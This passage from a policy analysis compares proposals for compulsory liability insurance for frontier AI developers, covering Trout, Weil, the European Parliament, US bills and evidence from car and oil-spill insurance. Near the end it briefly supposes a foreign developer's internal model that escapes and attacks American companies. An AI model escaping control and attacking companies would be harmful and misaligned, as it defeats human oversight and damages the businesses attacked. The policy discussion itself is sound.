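| European Parliament, 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Injury, property damage and some financial loss | Up to €2 million for injuries and €1 million for other losses | Yes, if a company's insurance fund was large enough |
| Trout's broad mandate | Many developers and deployers | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions | About $100 million | Yes |
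| Trout's narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes | About $2 billion or more | Not through a captive that insures only its parent |
| Weil, 2026 | AI developers | Harms that private insurers can afford to pay for | A minimum that the government sets for different circumstances | Unclear, but the plan relies on an insurer risking its own money |

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. Its plan capped the total compensation for everyone injured by the same operation of a system at €2 million, so ten people who each suffered €500,000 of harm would have recovered 40 percent of their losses. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, promising only to review the need for it later, and then withdrew the proposal.

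*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes insurance instead of licensed verifiers, whom developers would choose and pay. An insurer could hire the same experts but would lose money if they were too lenient. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge AI models itself.

Weil's policies would run for a year and cover a developer's whole business. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run or decided to release a model's weights (the numbers that let others run it), or if a model showed an unexpected ability. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because the insurer could not pay for losses that large either. The plan would therefore require insurers to disclose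 their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest dangers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required for nuclear power. American law requires large nuclear plants to carry as much cover as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. A similar rule for AI might start near the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly carries, far below Trout's $2 billion.

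Other proposals for mandates are less detailed. Stetler would make private insurance the first layer of a system with federal reinsurance as its last layer. LawAI would require cover for certain uses of AI, so the duty to insure could fall on a deployer such as a hospital.

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

No known law requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law also caps fines at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals made little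 progress.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, is the bill closest to Weil's plan. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil would amend it to connect verification to insurance. California's SB 813, which would have protected verified developers from lawsuits, failed in 2026.

Other proposals would make it easier to hold developers liable:

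- A draft by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would help outsiders sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.
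- A Rhode Island bill deals with harm that an AI system causes without its user intending it, according to the Rhode Island Legislature's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025).
- A model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

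The model bill does not list insurance among its main provisions, so victims could win in court against a developer that lacks the assets to pay them in full. But the bill's thresholds could help define the catastrophes that an insurance mandate should cover.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would make an insurance mandate nearly pointless. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety documents, so an insurer would rarely have to pay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill, and quoted Weil calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

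### Evidence from compulsory insurance for drivers

Weil argues that car insurance shows how a mandate can produce honest safety checks. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance, and because insurers pay for accidents, they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. Weil mentions that the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, a feature that protects people other than the buyer.

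The dates of American car insurance mandates weaken the case for compulsion. Massachusetts introduced the first mandate in 1927, New York and North Carolina followed in the late 1950s, and most other states acted in the 1970s or later. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, when only those three states had mandates, so voluntary insurance had already given them enough reason to found it. Compulsion may matter more for AI catastrophes, because few developers would buy enough cover voluntarily.

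The best-known study of compulsory car insurance, by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, found that it increased road deaths. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998 to compare changes in road deaths in states that introduced mandates with changes elsewhere. They used the mandates to estimate the effect of having more insured drivers, and found that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised road deaths by about 2 percent. In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, a mandate that cut the uninsured share from 15 to 12 percent would lead to about 60 more deaths a year.

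This estimate assumes that the mandates affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured. It would be too high if, for example, states introduced mandates when traffic was becoming more dangerous for other reasons. The policies also had low limits and involved little monitoring of how people drove, so the finding is a stronger warning about Trout's broad mandate than about one under which engineers inspect a few large customers.

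Workers' compensation is a more hopeful example. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that American injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers responsible for workplace injuries and insurers sent in inspectors and engineers. But most of those laws date from the 1910s, so the figures do not compare injury rates before and after the laws. Machines and working practices also changed over those two decades.

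Motor mandates also show how a fixed requirement can lose its value. California set its minimum cover for injuring one person at $15,000 in 1967 and did not raise it until 2025, when it became $30,000. Matching inflation would have required about $140,000. An AI mandate could go out of date much faster. In Trout's 2025 comparison of developers, $2 billion was roughly a year of Anthropic's revenue, but by late 2026 it was about 16 days' worth. A law could avoid this by tying the required amount to revenue or to how widely people use a developer's models.

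### Whether developers could get the required cover

A mandate becomes a ban if no insurer will sell the required policy. Trout expects that insurers will not offer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover, well short of the $2 billion the narrow mandate would require. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they do not. Such an association would make insurers share a risk that none of them wants to cover alone.

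Weil is less worried about the effect on developers. If a high premium makes a company slow down, Weil takes this as a sign that the system is working. This is reasonable when the premium reflects danger. But an insurer with no claims data may refuse to cover a careful developer because it cannot assess the risk, and that refusal makes no one safer unless the developer's model was dangerous.

Oil shipping shows that a shortage of insurance can be temporary. A 1990 American law required shipowners to prove they could pay for spills, and let claimants sue whoever guaranteed payment. The shipowners' mutual insurers refused to provide these guarantees, but specialist companies formed to offer them before the rule took effect for tankers at the end of 1994, and the tankers kept sailing. These companies knew the most they would owe for each ship and had records of past spills. A company covering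 AI catastrophes would also have a limit on what it owed, but it would have no comparable records.

### Power over new developers

Compulsory insurance would give insurers power over who can develop frontier AI. Trout accepts this and wants a single insurer, citing research that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. If that insurer were a mutual, established developers would help decide what a new competitor had to pay. Trout notes that American antitrust law would not let the mutual exclude companies arbitrarily, but an unaffordable premium could still keep them out. The law could require the insurer to accept any developer that met published safety standards, and could let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator.

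The cost would also be a much heavier burden for small developers than for large ones. Technology errors and omissions policies typically cost 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit, according to Trout, while catastrophe cover for AI could cost 10 percent. At that rate, a policy with a $2 billion limit would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $11.5 billion a quarter, but four times the revenue of a start-up that takes in $50 million a year. Trout would exempt smaller developers, or let their required cover grow with their activity. An exemption based on revenue would exempt even a small company with a very dangerous model, so the law would also need a test of what the model can do.

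Developers that release their models' weights cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it, or monitor how people use it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, they would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after a release. If an insurer charged $20 million a year for that risk, insuring a single release would cost $100 million, even if the developer earned nothing from it. The bill exempts universities, but a non-profit developer might be unable to pay that much. The charge might still be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one with no dangerous abilities.

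### Whether developers would leave

Developers might move to countries that don't require insurance. A US law could reduce this risk by requiring insurance from any company that sells access to a frontier model in the United States, wherever it trains the model. A developer that moved abroad would still need insurance to keep its American customers. The United States applied a similar rule to foreign ships that wanted to use its ports.

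A mandate based on sales works less well against a foreign developer that publishes weights for free, because the developer may have no American sales to lose and no American assets for a court to seize. A mandate could instead apply to the cloud companies and businesses that run the model, but they would be insuring a system that someone else had trained. A mandate based on sales would also miss a foreign developer that kept its model for internal use, even if the model escaped and attacked American companies.
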